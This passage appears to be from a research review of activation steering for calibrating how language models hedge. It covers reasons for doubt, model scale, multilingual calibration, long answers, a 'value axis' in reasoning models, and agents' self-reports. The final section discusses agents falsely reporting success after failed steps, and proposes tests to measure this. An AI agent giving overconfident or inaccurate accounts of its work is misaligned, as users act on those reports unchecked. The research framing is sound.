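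Another limit of both studies is that they only measured preferences between fixed answers. A vector could score well on this and still make the model's open-ended writing less fluent.

### Different reasons for doubt

If a model represents different reasons for doubt along different directions, one hedging vector may not suit them all. The researchers made the four directions in *U-Space* perpendicular, so those directions don't show how far apart the model's own representations are.

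Three of the questions that Braun and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B show why the reason matters:

| Question, in outline | Source of doubt | Qwen's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many issues a year does a "biweekly" newsletter have? | "Biweekly" has two meanings | 26, with a note that twice a week would mean 104 |
| Under-16s pay half price, and Sam paid £14. What is the full fare? | Sam's age is missing | £28, on the assumption that Sam is under 16 |
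| A manual and a bulletin from the same month give different torques. Which is right? | The sources conflict | The bulletin's, because it supersedes the manual |

The first answer handles the doubt well because it gives both readings. Adding "I'm not sure, but" to the second answer would not help much, since the reader needs to know that the fare depends on Sam's age.

One hedging direction could still work for all three questions if it controlled only how much doubt the model expresses, and the model inferred the reason from the question. The Manhattan example provides some evidence for this, since the steered answer correctly identified the third river as the uncertain part. But another steered answer from Llama gave a lack of real-time data as the reason for not knowing who won a race in 2013. Because the VUF comes from questions where the model usually lacks knowledge, it might produce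 "I can't verify this" even when the problem is an ambiguous word.

Braun and colleagues' steering experiments don't settle the matter. They added one direction at a time to Qwen3.5's middle and later layers while it read a question, and gave examples of the resulting hesitation but no success rates. A direct test would steer the model along the VUF on ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory questions, and ask people whether the model gives the right reason for its doubt.

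### Larger models

In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model that Ji and colleagues steered, MUC reduced confident errors by 21%, less than in any of the three smaller models. One larger model isn't enough to tell whether steering becomes less effective with size. The 70B model also had less mismatch to correct, since its verbal and semantic uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.60 before steering, compared with 0.34 in the 8B version.

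Studies of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B show that steering can also change confidence-related behaviour in medium-sized models, but these studies mostly concern ratings and abstention. None of the studies cited here steers hedging in a leading commercial model. Outside researchers generally can't access those models' activations, so the evidence would have to come from the developers.

### Other languages

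Only one of these studies, by Mazzaccara and colleagues, tested an intervention across languages. They found that the uncertainty features they had identified in English also seemed to work in Chinese and Italian. This is encouraging, but they tested a set of features in one small model, not the VUF.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) measured calibration without steering. They gave 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They measured each model's confidence in four ways, using its token probabilities, its agreement across ten samples, the percentage it stated, and the hedges in its answer.

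On average, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. The effect of language remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy, so knowing fewer answers in other languages doesn't fully explain it. Larger models were generally better calibrated.

People also interpreted the hedges differently in each language. Terranova and colleagues showed native speakers 80 answers per language, spread evenly over four levels of certainty. The speakers gave a lower and an upper limit for the model's apparent confidence that each answer was correct. The midpoint of these limits averaged 58% in Italian, 50% in English and 47% in Japanese.

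Some of this difference may come from the hedges rather than the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in each language and may have used stronger expressions in Italian than in Japanese. Either way, a hedge that the model treats as equally strong in both languages would leave an Italian reader more confident than a Japanese one.

Even if the VUF transferred perfectly between languages, developers would still have to set its strength separately for each one, using judges who interpret hedges as local readers do. A reasonable first experiment would be to translate the TriviaQA questions, extract a VUF in each language, and use each vector to steer answers in the others. None of the studies cited here does this.

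### Long answers

Ji and colleagues tested answers of at most one sentence and left longer ones to future work. Semantic entropy over whole answers is a poor measure of whether a long answer needs hedging, because two long answers can differ in many small ways.

Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims and gives the same version of each claim 90% of the time. If the claims vary independently, only about 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of samples give the usual version of all ten. Three or four of ten samples would then share one meaning, and most of the others would each have a different one, so the normalised entropy would be about 0.8. For a single claim on which nine of ten samples agree, it would be only 0.14. MUC would therefore push hard towards doubt throughout the biography, even though each claim is fairly dependable.

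A method for long answers would have to estimate uncertainty for each claim and adjust the steering strength as the model writes. Braun and colleagues point to existing methods for estimating uncertainty claim by claim, for example by comparing individual claims across samples. None of the studies cited here combines these methods with steering along the VUF. It is also unclear whether steering meant for one claim would still affect the next, since a hedge becomes part of the model's input for the rest of the answer.

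### Reasoning models

Repeated sampling is slow for models that reason at length before answering. Braun and colleagues found that computing semantic entropy added at least 55.6 seconds per question in Gemma 4 31B, while their own score added less than a thousandth of a second.

Output length alone also predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.68, because models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. When the researchers compared only outputs of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.52 for length, 0.66 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for their score. Reading uncertainty from activations therefore looks like a good replacement for sampling in these models, though none of the scores is very accurate.

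Steering a reasoning model can change how it reasons as well as how it describes its answer. Cheng and colleagues found this with ratings and the word "Wait". *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found something similar with a direction for *value*, defined as the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goal.

To find this direction in Qwen3-8B, the researchers used 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph written after the player discovers the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the rule is met (here, before the dash) from the average activation afterward. The value axis is the mean of these differences over all conversations.

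With new rules, the axis separated the two parts of the paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95. This test is less convincing because the second part always comes later, so a direction that represented position in the paragraph would also separate them.

The evidence from mathematics is stronger. Jiang and colleagues had the model solve 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. Activations from just before the reply projected further along the axis when the model was confident, and this projection distinguished confident replies from unconfident ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The projection also fell sharply just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait" and changed its approach.

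Jiang and colleagues then steered the model in both directions.

| Behaviour | Steering towards high value | Steering towards low value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says a partial solution will probably succeed | More often | Less often |
| Backtracks while solving a problem | Less often | More often |
| Writes code | Shorter, with fewer comments | Longer, with rambling comments |

When the researchers asked the model whether the solution would be *incorrect*, steering had the opposite effect on "yes", so it did not just make the model more agreeable.

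These side effects are a problem for anyone who only wants to correct the wording. Pushing the model towards low value might make its final answer sound suitably uncertain, but it would also change the reasoning. That change could be useful if the extra backtracking catches real errors, but the main experiments measured only how often the model backtracked, not whether it was right to do so.

The axis also seems to depend partly on whether code looks right, not only on whether it is correct. On 225 programming problems, the model's activations had higher values on the axis for correct code than for corrupted versions. But replacing the variable names with single letters, which makes code harder to read without changing how it works, lowered the values more than introducing real bugs did.

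Training can shift the axis too. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The preferred word then had the highest value of the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. In a test of 20 of these models, asking them to use their preferred word in variable names also made them write fewer comments. Rewarding a habit can evidently make a model act more confidently on an unrelated task without making it more likely to succeed.

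Jiang and colleagues suggest that the hedging direction and other known confidence signals could be components of this more general value direction. A simple first check would be to extract the VUF from Qwen3-8B and calculate its cosine with the value axis. Researchers could then remove from each direction the component it shares with the other, and steer along what remains to test whether the model can hedge more without also backtracking more.

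### Agents reporting on their own work

An agent that edits software or books travel usually ends by reporting whether it succeeded, and its user may act on that report without checking. None of the studies cited here tests whether steering a model's hedging or confidence makes these reports more accurate. *The Value Axis* comes closest, but its mathematics and programming experiments did not involve an agent using tools to carry out a task.

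Results from trivia may not carry over to agents, because agents have different reasons to be unsure. In trivia, uncertainty is mostly about whether the model remembers a fact. An agent's confidence should depend on what happened during the task, such as a failed test, a skipped step or an error message it ignored. The VUF may have little connection to any of these.

An agent could express the right confidence in each step of a long task and still be far too confident in the final result. If a task has 20 independent steps that each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 36%.

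A good test would be to give an agent programming tasks with hidden checks, let it finish them without steering, and steer it only while it writes its report. The work would be the same with and without steering, so any improvement would have to come from the report. The researchers could count how many confident claims of success were false, and use AUROC to measure how well hedging distinguished the failed tasks from the successful ones.
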